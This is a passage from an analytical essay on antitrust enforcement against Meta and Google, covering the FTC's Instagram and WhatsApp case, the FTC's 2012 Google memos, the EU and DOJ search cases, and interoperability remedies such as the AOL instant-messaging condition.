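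The authorities also formally considered stopping the WhatsApp deal and chose not to. The effect of that decision on competition is unknown. The FTC later argued that Facebook had feared WhatsApp would become a social network. Messaging apps in China, Japan and South Korea did add social features, but none became a big social network in the United States or Europe. The effect on privacy is easier to judge. The European Commission considered the issue of account linking in its review, and a binding rule against it would have prevented Facebook from linking WhatsApp and Facebook accounts in 2016. The rule would have had a modest effect, since WhatsApp encrypted its messages and the linking mainly involved phone numbers and other account data.

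### The FTC's attempt to undo the deals

In December 2020 the FTC used the right it had reserved and sued over the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases. It sued under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company to keep a monopoly by means other than competing well, and alleged that Facebook had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011. Forty-six states also sued over the purchases. Judge James Boasberg dismissed their case in 2021 because they had waited too long, and an appeals court agreed in 2023, but that defence doesn't work against the federal government.

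Boasberg also dismissed the FTC's first complaint, because the agency had merely asserted that Facebook had a monopoly. He accepted a fuller version in 2022, ruled in 2024 that it could go to trial but warned that it faced hard questions, and heard more than six weeks of testimony in spring 2025. On 18 November 2025 he ruled for Meta.

The result depended largely on when Meta had to hold a monopoly. The FTC had sued under a law that lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules. Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the present tense strictly, so the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the judgment. A past violation with lingering effects was not enough. He allowed that the FTC's alternative "might be a sensible statutory scheme", but said that Congress had not passed it. He also wrote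 that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or 2020. The court did not decide whether Facebook was a monopolist when it bought Instagram or whether the purchase was anticompetitive.

In the FTC's case against Meta, the court decided which apps compete with Facebook and Instagram now. The FTC counted only Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, where people also keep up with friends. Meta wanted to add TikTok and YouTube. Courts usually settle such disputes by imagining that one company owns every product in the proposed market and asking whether it could profit from raising prices by about 5 per cent. If it couldn't, because too many customers would switch to products outside the market, the market is too narrow. Facebook and Instagram are free, so the equivalent of a price rise is making the apps slightly worse, for example by showing more ads.

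Nobody had run that exact test, so Boasberg relied on experiments and accidents. He gave most weight to an experiment by Meta's expert, the economist John List, who recorded how 6,000 people used their phones for four weeks. For the next four weeks, List paid a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and they cut their time on the app by about two-thirds. He then divided each other app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the payments. An app that took 10 per cent of people's time before the payments and 10 per cent of the freed time would score 1, showing no special link with Facebook or Instagram.

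| Where the freed time went | Paid to use Facebook less | Paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| The other Meta app | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The natural experiments supported the same conclusion. When Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time and YouTube came next, while Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. Time spent on Facebook rose 7 per cent during a 90-minute YouTube outage in 2018. When TikTok shut down in the United States for half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58 to 72 per cent more than on earlier weekends and Facebook 10 to 12 per cent more.

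India was the only long test, because it banned TikTok in 2020 and kept the ban. List compared India with a weighted mix of other countries whose usage before the ban had followed the same trend. Nine months after the ban, Indians spent over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, while usage in the comparison group had not changed. Time on Instagram rose by 150 per cent in India and by about 25 per cent in the comparison group.

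If the market included TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent in it, far below any share that courts treat as a monopoly. If YouTube was left out, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54 per cent, down from 58 per cent in 2022. Boasberg thought that was also too low to show a monopoly.

In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*, Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues (2026), six economists who support the FTC's appeal, say that the judge committed the Cellophane fallacy. In 1956 the Supreme Court found that DuPont had no monopoly in cellophane because buyers would switch to other wrappings if the price rose. But a monopolist raises its price until any further rise would drive away too many buyers, so customers' readiness to leave may be a sign of monopoly. Suppose competition would hold Facebook to 10 ads in every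 100 posts, and a monopoly had let it reach 20. If a test measures how many users would leave if Facebook added more ads, it will find many when it starts from 20 but might find very few when it starts from 10.

Boasberg had considered this objection and answered that a monopoly price wouldn't change which apps came top of the list, and couldn't explain why people went to Instagram when TikTok shut down. He added that Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7 per cent more time on it, so ads couldn't be distorting the results much. The economists read the same number as a sign of monopoly, since a company whose users barely react to ads has little reason to show fewer. They also note that an outage removes a product entirely, so what people switch to may not be in the same market. In a power cut, for example, people may go to an air-conditioned cinema, though cinemas don't compete with electricity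 suppliers.

Boasberg had strong evidence of TikTok's effect on Meta today, but it can't show what competition was like in 2012, when TikTok didn't exist and, according to the economists, Facebook and Instagram were the only two large apps of their kind.

The FTC gave notice of its appeal in January 2026. In its opening brief in May, it said that no other court had required it to prove a violation at the time of the decision, according to MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026). It wants the court to judge the violation as of the date of the lawsuit. Twenty-nine state attorneys general support the FTC, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Files Brief in Meta Antitrust Case* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which backs Meta, attributed the lawsuit to "regulator's remorse" in *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject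 FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*. The FTC was still pressing to revive the case in October, MediaPost (2026) reported in *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*. Observers quoted by Koenig (2026) in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* expected the ruling to be hard to overturn. Even if the court accepts the earlier date, the FTC might still lose, because TikTok already had 93 million monthly users in the United States by September 2020.

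The case is good evidence for one premise of the missed-window claim, that acting later is harder. In 2012 the FTC could have relied on merger law's lower standard of proof. Thirteen years later it had to show a current monopoly in a market that had changed. The economists add that this rule rewards delay, since a company can drag out a lawsuit until a new rival appears. But an authority can still undo a completed deal if it moves quickly. Facebook bought Giphy, a library of animated images, in May 2020. The CMA ordered Facebook to sell it in November 2021, and Shutterstock bought it in 2023 for $53 million, a small fraction of what Facebook had paid.

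### Instagram without Facebook

If regulators had blocked the deal, Instagram might have stayed independent, as Snapchat did after it turned down a Facebook offer in 2013. Investors had just put $50 million into Instagram, so it could have operated for a while without revenue. Facebook would probably have copied its features, as it copied Snapchat's disappearing "stories" in 2016. Snapchat survived but stayed much smaller than Instagram. Facebook's engineers and advertising sales force also contributed to Instagram's growth, although Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom testified in 2025 that Zuckerberg had kept it short of staff because he saw it as a threat to Facebook.

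Another company might have bought Instagram. ITPro wrote that Facebook had kept it from two rivals, Twitter and Google. Google had made YouTube far bigger after buying it, while Twitter bought the video app Vine in 2012 and closed it a few years later. Or Instagram might have failed, as Path did in 2018. With 80 million users, it was much better placed than the apps the OFT had compared it with, so failure seems the least likely of the three.

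A separate Instagram would probably have eased complaints about concentrated advertising. Meta's court filings put Instagram's advertising revenue at $32.4 billion in 2021, more than a quarter of the company's total. An independent owner would have competed with Facebook to sell that space, giving advertisers more bargaining power. List's experiment supports this, even though it helped Meta win its case. Facebook users who cut back turned to Instagram at four times its normal share, more than to any other app. The two apps had grown alike under one owner by then, so the figure may overstate how closely they would have competed. The effect would have been large if Instagram had grown on its own to anything like its present size, but it could also have failed or shrunk, so the likely effect is modest.

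Users might have noticed less of a difference. Meta has to offer Europeans a version without ads, for €5.99 a month on the web, and fewer than one in 10,000 have subscribed. A rival that promised fewer ads or less tracking might not have drawn many people away.

A separate Instagram would probably have done little about the complaint that these apps are built to keep people, especially teenagers, scrolling. Competition from TikTok led Meta to fill Instagram with short videos chosen by an algorithm, on which it spent about $4 billion in 2024. In a test by Meta, people who had the videos spent almost 50 per cent more time on Instagram than people who did not. An independent Instagram funded by advertising would have had the same reason to copy TikTok. Separation could even have made the problem worse, because Instagram would also have had to compete with Facebook for people's time.

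## Monopoly investigations of Google

Google built its position in search mostly without buying rivals, so authorities could do little to limit it through merger review. They had to argue that it was abusing its power or keeping a monopoly unlawfully. In the United States, this required a case under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, like the one the FTC later brought against Facebook. In such a case, the agency must identify specific conduct that shuts out rivals and show that the harm outweighs any benefit to users.

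The FTC opened a formal investigation of Google in June 2011 and closed it in January 2013. Much of the advice the commissioners received is now public. In 2015 the FTC accidentally released a staff report while answering a records request from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to eWeek's *Document Shows FTC Staff Wanted to Sue Google on Antitrust Issues*. In March 2021 Politico published 312 pages of internal memos. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has worked at Google and on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has since published detailed notes on the memos.

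### What the FTC's lawyers advised

The FTC's staff collected 9.5 million pages of documents but could read only a small part of them, and they questioned Google's executives and employees at 17 hearings. In a memo dated 8 August 2012, lawyers in the FTC's Bureau of Competition recommended suing Google over three practices.

One was scraping. Google had copied reviews from sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor into its own local listings. When Yelp objected, Google threatened to remove it from ordinary search results too, a loss few websites could withstand. The lawyers thought this conduct would discourage sites from investing in new content. They suggested letting sites keep their material out of Google's specialised services without losing their place in the main results.

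The lawyers also objected that Google's terms stopped advertisers from using software to automatically manage the same campaign on Google and on rival systems. The restriction made it more expensive to advertise on Bing as well.

Finally, the lawyers wanted to end exclusive agreements with websites that offered Google's search and search ads. They found only modest harm to the websites but thought the agreements denied Microsoft the volume of searches it needed. Search engines use people's clicks to improve their rankings. Udi Manber, formerly Google's head of search quality, testified that if 80 per cent of people clicked on the second result for some query, Google would eventually move it to the top. Google replied that the benefits of volume soon diminish. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said that, as a rough rule, doubling the number of queries improved quality by about 1 per cent. The lawyers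 admitted that they couldn't easily tell how much a higher volume would help Bing.

The lawyers did not recommend suing over the most public complaint, that Google favoured its own shopping and local services in search results, though they called it a close call. They had evidence that Google put its product results above those of comparison sites, and in 2008 its staff estimated that giving Google's results top placement would cost $154 million a year in lost advertising. According to eBay's data for early 2012, people clicked on the top result 21 per cent of the time when it came from Google's product results, 31 per cent when it was an eBay link and 38 per cent when it was an ordinary result. But courts had been reluctant to judge product design, and the lawyers accepted that many users benefited from having maps, prices and reviews on the results page.

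A separate memo covered Google's contracts with Apple and the large wireless carriers, which made Google the default search engine on phones. The lawyers advised suing to block future exclusive deals of this kind, according to EPIC's *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021). They cited Google documents showing that mobile searches rose from 9.5 to 17.3 per cent of the total during 2011. Google and Microsoft both expected mobile to overtake desktop soon.

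### The economists' memo and the vote

The FTC's Bureau of Economics disagreed with most of this. Its economists put mobile at about 8 per cent of searches and thought it too small to matter much, though they acknowledged its rapid growth. They expected BlackBerry and Windows Mobile to compete with Apple's phones. They also considered the effort of switching search engines trivial, because a user could change the default with "a few taps". Luu reports that the two directors who reviewed the lawyers' and economists' memos both leaned towards the economists.

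All five commissioners voted in January 2013 to close the investigation of Google's search results. Google promised by letter to let websites keep their content out of its specialised services and to drop the limits on advertising tools. It had also removed a clause about preferred placement from its standard agreement with websites. The promises did not cover the contracts for phones.

Some of the judgements in the memos can now be checked. The later figures in the table come from Luu, Politico's reporting as quoted in *The FTC Did Not 'Fumble the Future' in Its Google Search Investigation* (Manne and Auer, 2021), and the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

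| Who | Judgement in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Mobile is a small part of search | About 62% of queries came from phones and tablets by 2021 |
| Economists | BlackBerry and Windows Mobile provide competition | Nearly all American smartphones run Apple's or Google's software |
| Economists | Yahoo and Bing hold a steady 30% of searches | Google had nearly 90% by 2020, and Bing 6% |
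| Economists | Defaults are easy to change, so they matter little | Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 under its default contracts |
| Lawyers | Mobile search will soon overtake desktop | It did |
| Lawyers | Apart from search and social media, new kinds of online ads have limited room to grow | YouTube alone sold $28.8 billion of ads in 2021 |

Luu argues that people in the industry would have spotted the economists' errors at once. Companies such as Google were already designing for phones first. BlackBerry's market share fell from about 14 per cent to 6 per cent while the investigation was under way. One director suggested finding out what Google paid for its defaults, but Luu found no sign that anyone did. Google was paying Apple $1 billion a year by 2014, which suggests that defaults mattered.

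Manne and Auer, who defend the FTC, reply that wrong forecasts are normal in fast-changing markets and that the lawyers made them too. A Politico article that blamed the economists listed the remark about advertising among the failed predictions, but according to Luu's notes the remark came from the lawyers' report. Manne and Auer also dispute the lawyers' claim that 92 per cent of Yelp's visitors came from Google. That figure left out Yelp's phone apps, which its chief executive said that year accounted for 40 per cent of its searches. Luu replies that a site can keep going with its existing users for a while after losing its source of new ones, and he points to Yelp's decline. Booking.com, Airbnb and Zillow grew large in the same years, so Google did not shut out every specialised site.

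The commissioners defended themselves in the 2015 *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez, and Commissioners Julie Brill and Maureen Ohlhausen*, writing that their decision on search matched the advice of the lawyers, the economists and the general counsel, and that Google had kept its promises. Their account is accurate for the complaint that Google favoured its own results. It is harder to reconcile with the mobile memo, which became public only in 2021, because the lawyers wanted to sue in that case.

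*The 2012 FTC staff papers*, Google's own account (Lipscomb, 2021), quotes the lawyers as saying that Google's partners had "no interest in being released from their current contracts". But according to the Department of Justice, Apple asked Google in 2009 and again in 2012 for the option to make other search engines the default while keeping its share of the advertising revenue, and Google refused.

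The FTC had evidence in its own files that could have prevented its mistake about mobile search. In 2011 the ratio of mobile to desktop searches doubled, from about 0.1 to 0.2. Had it kept doubling every year, mobile would have overtaken desktop during 2014, and Google said in 2015 that this had happened in the United States. The FTC's economists had a stronger argument about remedies. Ken Heyer, one of their senior officials, wrote that a remedy strong enough to work would be out of proportion to the violation and that a weaker one would achieve nothing. Better forecasts of mobile use would not have answered that objection.

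### Europe's case over shopping results

The European Commission had opened its own investigation of Google in November 2010. In May 2012 Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, wrote to Google with four concerns. Three resembled those of the FTC's lawyers: copied content, exclusive advertising agreements and limits on moving advertising campaigns to other systems. The fourth was that Google favoured its own specialised services in search results.

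Almunia wanted a settlement, and Google made its first offer that June. After two more rounds, he announced in February 2014 that he would accept Google's terms, but complainants objected and he withdrew his support that autumn. His successor, Margrethe Vestager, brought formal charges over Google's shopping service in 2015. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival comparison sites the same way as its own. Google responded by letting those sites bid for places in its shopping box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

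Luu thinks the order made little or no difference, because it came five to ten years late and changed too little. By 2017 comparison sites had lost most of their users to Google. Manne and Auer agree that the European remedies disappointed the enforcers. They say the remedies may have been too weak, or Google's position may never have depended on the conduct.

Research on search rankings gives some reason to blame the remedy. *An engine not a camera* (2024) reports experiments that changed the position of results on Google and Bing and measured clicks. Position had a larger effect for queries with many possible results, as is typical of shopping. Rankings can therefore steer buyers, but the Commission's order left Google in control of the page. An American court would probably have been even more cautious about product design. It would also have started later, since the Commission was already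 two years into its case when the FTC closed its own.

### The American case over defaults

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, mainly over the default contracts that the FTC's lawyers had wanted to challenge. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully kept monopolies in general search and in search text ads. About half of all American searches went through browsers and devices covered by the contracts, and another 20 per cent were made in Chrome, Google's own browser, by users who had downloaded it themselves. Mehta found that many people do not know they have a default search engine or can change it. He treated the contracts as exclusive in practice, following a 2001 appeals ruling against Microsoft.

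In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, its voice assistant or its AI model Gemini. He also ordered it to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with competitors, and to supply them with search results and text ads. A committee of technical experts oversees the remedies. They last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. A Virginia judge has since declined to break up Google's advertising technology business. By the count in Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American agencies have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies.

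Mehta also rejected a ban on payments for default positions, although he acknowledged that distributors would probably stay with Google because it could pay more. He worried that a ban would hurt phone makers, carriers and browser companies that depend on the money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gets most of its income from Google.

Generative AI affected Mehta's remedies. He extended access to Google's data and results to AI companies that plan to compete with search engines, and he hoped that AI products would bring the competition that search had lacked. Cooper, Fletcher, Gaynor and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae*, call that hope amorphous because a new AI service needs the same default positions that Google can still buy. They propose "Pay for Half", a rule that would let Google pay for default status on only a fraction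 of devices. According to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy*, Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali claim in another brief that AI cannot constrain Google's monopoly because the monopoly's profits paid for Google's AI.

Both sides appealed. Google says Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department and the states want the payment ban. The department's lawyers argue that AI now threatens Google's dominance and that a "competitive window may close" while Google can use its monopoly profits to block that threat. In October 2026 both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

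The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not yet had to hand over any data. The technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the criteria for which companies qualify, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In the autumn Google was still arguing in the trial court that the government's proposals for carrying out the order went too far.

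### What a remedy in 2013 would have done

The best evidence on defaults comes from a field experiment that Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran in spring 2024 and reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They recruited American desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension for about two months. The final sample was 1,461 people, nearly all of whom used Google at the start.

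The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it. Only 1.2 per cent of Google users chose Bing. They offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent switched. When these people were then asked to choose freely, 33 per cent kept Bing, and most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Of the 81 per cent who accepted, almost half were still using Bing two months later. Some preferred it by then, but others said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

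The FTC's economists were therefore right that switching is easy but wrong to conclude that defaults don't matter. Most Google users have never tried Bing long enough to judge it, and about a third of users rarely reconsider their search engine. Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate how different remedies would affect the desktop market.

| Remedy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Ask people to choose a search engine when they install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points |
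| Make Bing the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points, but users lose the equivalent of $73 each a year |
| Make Bing the default first, then ask people to choose | Google loses 15 points and users are about as well off as before |
| Give Bing Google's data on searches and clicks | Little change |

The estimate for data sharing supports Brin more than the FTC's lawyers in the old argument about volume. With Google's data, Bing's users would click on a result an estimated 24.8 per cent of the time, up from 23.5 per cent. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, and the estimate leaves out the extra advertising revenue that more users would bring a search engine to invest. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one has consulted for Google on litigation. The experiment did not cover phones, where changing the default may be harder.

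Choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine, have also been tried in practice. After the Commission's 2018 decision on Android, Google's phone software, new Android phones in Europe began to show one, with little effect. In Russia, a complaint by the search company Yandex led to a choice screen in 2017, and Yandex went on to overtake Google. Luu attributes the difference to the strength of Google's main rival. Yandex still had more than a third of the Russian market when it complained, while Bing had under 4 per cent of Europe's in 2018. In 2012 Bing and Yahoo together had about 30 per cent of American searches, by the economists' figures, so Google's competition in the United States was then closer to that in Russia than in Europe. Yahoo's results already came from Bing, which was losing $2 billion a year, and Microsoft later cut its investment. Luu suggests that a choice screen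 in 2012 might have persuaded Microsoft to keep spending, but calls this highly speculative.

A lawsuit would have taken too long to have that effect. The Justice Department's case took just over five years from complaint to final judgment. At the same speed, an FTC suit filed in January 2013 would have ended in early 2018, by which time Microsoft had scaled Bing back. Only a quick settlement could have helped, and Google did settle with the FTC on smaller points.

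A ban on exclusive contracts would not have stopped Google from outbidding Microsoft for default positions. It could have let Apple offer its users more choice, as Apple wanted to in 2012, but Apple told the FTC that its customers overwhelmingly preferred Google. Stopping Google's payments for default positions would have affected the market more, but it could have badly damaged Mozilla and left users with fewer browsers to choose from.

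| Option for the FTC in 2012–13 | Liveness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Let sites opt out of scraping and end limits on advertising tools | Adopted, as promises by Google | Small |
| End exclusive search agreements with websites | Formally considered and rejected | Small |
| Stop Google from favouring its own results | Formally considered and rejected | Small |
| End exclusive default contracts on phones | Formally considered and rejected | Modest |

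Challenging Google's phone contracts was more realistic than challenging the Instagram deal because the FTC's own lawyers had recommended it in writing, even though the commissioners' votes were unanimous in both cases. That challenge could have had a large effect, but only if Google had quickly accepted a choice screen and Microsoft had kept investing.

The government has kept its legal powers over Google despite the delay. Mehta's order goes further than anything the FTC's lawyers proposed in 2012, since it includes data sharing and covers AI products. But there is no longer a second search engine strong enough to benefit from such an order.

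## Requiring platforms to connect with rivals

Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data because smaller search engines lack it. Small social networks lack users, so the equivalent remedy for them is interoperability, which would let their users communicate with users of the large network. Interoperability goes further than letting people export their data, because someone who leaves Facebook with a copy of her photos still can't message the friends who stayed from her new network.

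Email already works this way. All providers follow a shared protocol, a published set of rules for formatting and delivering messages. When a Gmail user writes to someone on Outlook, Google's server passes the message to Microsoft's, an arrangement engineers call server-to-server federation. A company can instead keep its network closed to other servers but let outside software log in. An outside app can then show a person's Facebook messages beside her other messages, but she still needs a Facebook account, and Facebook can cut off the app.

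Suppose a large service has 90 users and a small one has 10. Without a connection between them, a newcomer can reach 90 people on the large service or 10 on the small one. If the two connect fully, a newcomer can reach all 100 from either one and can choose by features or privacy. Most connections carry only some features, though. If a contact on the other service is worth half as much as one on the same service, joining the large service is worth 90 + 5 = 95 same-service contacts and joining the small one is worth 10 + 45 = 55, so half of the original gap remains. If the large service's users also have to switch the connection on, and one in ten does, joining the small one is worth only 10 + 4.5 = 14.5.

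Large services refuse to connect because their users lose less without a link. With the same numbers, each user of the large service loses 10 contacts, while each user of the small service loses 90.

### AOL's instant messaging

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to make AOL connect its instant messaging services with rivals' before the 2005 to 2015 period when regulators supposedly missed their chance. In January 2000 AOL, the largest internet provider in the United States, agreed to merge with Time Warner, which owned the second-largest group of cable systems. AOL also ran the two leading instant messaging services, AIM and ICQ. When smaller companies tried to connect to its users, AOL blocked them, citing security, privacy and performance.

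The FCC had a say because the merger transferred Time Warner's cable licences. It found in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001) that AOL had more messaging users than all its rivals combined, and that this lead would let it dominate the video messaging that cable lines would soon make possible. The FCC barred AOL Time Warner from offering new video messaging over its own cable lines until the company met one of three tests, but did not order AOL to open its existing text messaging. AOL could adopt a recognised standard for server-to-server connection, sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor and then two more within 180 days, or prove that circumstances had changed enough to make the condition unnecessary. It had to report on its progress every 180 days, and the condition would expire after five years.

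The order is an unusually clear official argument for acting early. AOL wanted the FCC to write a rule for the whole industry instead. The FCC replied that by the time it finished such a rule, AOL's dominance might be "beyond correction by marketplace forces", and regulators might then have to supervise the company for decades. If video messaging turned out not to matter, the condition would have done little harm. In the earlier worked example's terms, the FCC thought C was small and L was large.

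AOL never met either of the tests that involved connecting. It built a gateway that linked its servers to those of Lotus, a maker of business software, and reported that the trial had worked in a limited way. Murphy reported in *‘Technical challenges’ spike AOL IM interoperability* that AOL told the FCC in July 2002 it had put this work aside because of technical difficulties and cost. AOL preferred deals like the one it had made with Apple, whose iChat program logged in to AOL's network while AOL ran the whole system. AOL filed a fourth report in early 2003, and that April it asked the FCC to remove the condition, arguing that the market had changed.

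The commissioners agreed by three votes to two. In the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003), the majority relied on AOL's share of messaging users.

| Date | AOL's share |
|---|---|
| June 1999 | 100% |
| March 2000 | 75.3% |
| December 2000 | 61.5% |
| February 2003 | 58.5% |

The majority reasoned that AOL's share would have grown if the market had been tipping. Microsoft and Yahoo had gained users, and many people used more than one service, which suggested that nobody was locked in. A program called Trillian already let people use all three networks from one window. Michael Powell, the chairman, had opposed the condition in 2001. He argued in his *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* that it gave AOL's competitors a reason not to cooperate, because Microsoft and Yahoo had launched video messaging and agreeing to connect would help AOL enter the same market. Neither company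 had asked the FCC to keep the condition.

Commissioners Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein dissented. AOL had to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, and a fall of about three percentage points in two years didn't persuade them. Their *Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting* pointed out that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined. It also objected that the figures mixed consumers with office workers, who mostly message colleagues and don't need a large public network. Gerald Faulhaber and David Farber, who according to InternetNews had been the FCC's chief economist and chief technologist when it reviewed the merger, had made the same argument to the agency. They opposed lifting the condition but conceded that two stable competitors made tipping less likely.

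The figures don't support crediting the condition with AOL's decline. AOL lost 38 points in the 18 months before the FCC acted and only three in the 26 months afterwards. The measuring firm changed how it counted users in late 2002, so the three-point loss is uncertain. Lifting the condition didn't save AOL either. Skype launched the same month as the FCC's 2003 decision and became the leading service for internet calls without owning any cables. AIM lost its users to text messages and social networks, and AOL closed it in 2017.

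So the majority was right that AOL would not dominate video messaging. But the services that replaced AIM were closed too, and a condition on one merger could not apply to them. Powell said that if interoperability was good policy, the FCC should require it of every company through a general rule. The FCC never proposed one. Its authority to issue such a rule was doubtful, and became more doubtful in 2010, when a federal appeals court limited its power over internet services. The FCC had been able to act against AOL because Time Warner held licences for its cable systems. It had no similar power over Facebook, which owned no cable systems.

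### Microsoft's protocols

American courts imposed a broader duty to connect on Microsoft. The Justice Department and a group of states had sued it in 1998 for unlawfully protecting its Windows monopoly. An appeals court upheld much of the case in 2001 but threw out a lower court's order to break up the company. In November 2002, a judge approved a settlement that required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's servers. The hope was that other companies would build servers that worked as well with Windows as Microsoft's did, and that programs running on those servers would make Windows less important.

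Microsoft took years to write documentation that other engineers could use. The decree was due to end in 2007, but the judge extended it until May 2011, largely because of this delay. A few dozen companies bought licences. None of them threatened Windows, which still ran on about nine in ten personal computers when the decree ended.

The European Commission ordered similar disclosures in 2004, and Microsoft complied after losing its appeal in 2007. That December it sold its documentation to the developers of Samba, free software that lets other kinds of server share files with Windows computers. Samba's developers used it to build a version, released in 2012, that could replace one of Microsoft's server products in an office. Requiring disclosure therefore helped a rival that already had users and wanted the information, but this took eight years and a court ruling against Microsoft, and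 had little effect on Microsoft's market share.

Some people credit the American case with a much larger effect, saying it left Google room to grow. Most people used Microsoft's browser in the early 2000s, and Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine. The decree also stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted other companies' software. In 2006 Google paid Dell to install its search tools on new computers, a deal that Microsoft might once have prevented. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2019 that the case had distracted the company and caused it to lose the market for phone software.

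But Microsoft did not have its own search engine until about 2005, when Google was already far ahead. Its lateness was a mistake of judgement, and there is no good evidence that fear of the courts caused it. When Google complained in 2006 that a new version of Microsoft's browser would favour Microsoft's search engine, the Justice Department saw no violation, because the browser kept the choices that users and computer makers had made. Google did win some changes to Windows Vista's desktop search in 2007. If the case against Microsoft helped Google, the bans on punishing partners are a more likely reason than the protocol licences, which had nothing to do with search. How much Google would have grown without the case is unknown.

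### Companies that opened up and then closed

Between 2005 and 2015 several companies connected their services without being ordered to. Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, in 2005 using XMPP, an open protocol for instant messages, and in 2006 it let users exchange messages with people on any other XMPP server. Microsoft and Yahoo connected their messaging services the same year. In 2007 Google and several social networks, including MySpace and LinkedIn, backed OpenSocial, a common standard for the games and other small programs that ran inside social networks. OpenSocial let a developer write a program once for many networks, but it did not let a MySpace user message a friend on LinkedIn. Facebook never joined OpenSocial. In 2010 it let people use its chat through outside programs that supported XMPP, but it didn't connect its chat to other servers.

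Most of these links had closed by 2015. Microsoft and Yahoo cut theirs in 2012. In 2013 Google replaced Talk with Hangouts, which did not connect to other companies' chat services, and let the old connections lapse. Google said few people used them and the other large networks had not opened theirs in return. Its chief executive, Larry Page, complained that Microsoft had just connected to Google's chat without allowing the reverse. The open connections had also brought spam. Facebook shut its XMPP connection in 2015.

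Companies also cut off competitors they saw as threats. Twitter stopped Instagram's users from finding their Twitter friends in July 2012, after Facebook had agreed to buy Instagram. That December Instagram stopped its photos from appearing inside Twitter, though people could still post links. Only months earlier, the British authority that cleared the purchase had decided that Facebook had little reason to restrict posting to other networks. In January 2013 Facebook blocked Vine, Twitter's new video app, from finding users' Facebook friends. Antitrust law offered these companies little help. In 2021 Judge Boasberg ruled that Facebook's general policy of refusing access to competitors was lawful, because American law rarely requires even a monopolist to help its rivals. He also ruled that the FTC had waited too long to challenge the refusals of 2013.

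Power Ventures tried to connect to Facebook without Facebook's permission. Its website, Power.com, let people manage several social network accounts in one place. In late 2008 it encouraged its users to invite their Facebook friends to Power.com. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses, and Facebook sued.

In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Power had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law of 1986, by continuing to access Facebook after receiving its letter. Power's users had agreed to let it into their accounts, but the court held that their permission was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. Power had shut down in 2011, and a judge later cut the damages from about $3 million to about $80,000. The case is an awkward test because of the mass invitations, which gave Facebook a fair complaint about unwanted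 messages whether or not it feared a competitor. But the ruling also applied to services that send no invitations, so a company that wanted to attract Facebook's users by showing them their Facebook messages could now face a lawsuit as well as a technical block.

### Who proposed a duty for social networks

Hardly anyone with power proposed requiring platforms to connect with rivals between 2005 and 2015. In its Digital Agenda of 2010, the European Commission said it would study ways to make significant technology companies license the information others needed to connect. The agenda did not single out social networks, and in 2013 Commission staff decided against proposing a law. The researchers Ian Brown and Christopher Marsden argued in their 2013 book *Regulating Code* that dominant social networks should have to interoperate. The legal scholar Inge Graef examined such requirements in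 a 2015 article.

The ACCESS Act of 2019, whose sponsors included Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, seems to have been the first bill in Congress to require platforms to connect with rivals. A mandate for social networks was therefore only discussed between 2005 and 2015. The bill did not become law.

The European Parliament later tried to require social networks to connect with rivals under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the 2022 EU law that sets duties for the largest platforms. Member state governments accepted this requirement for messaging services but agreed only to reconsider social networks later.

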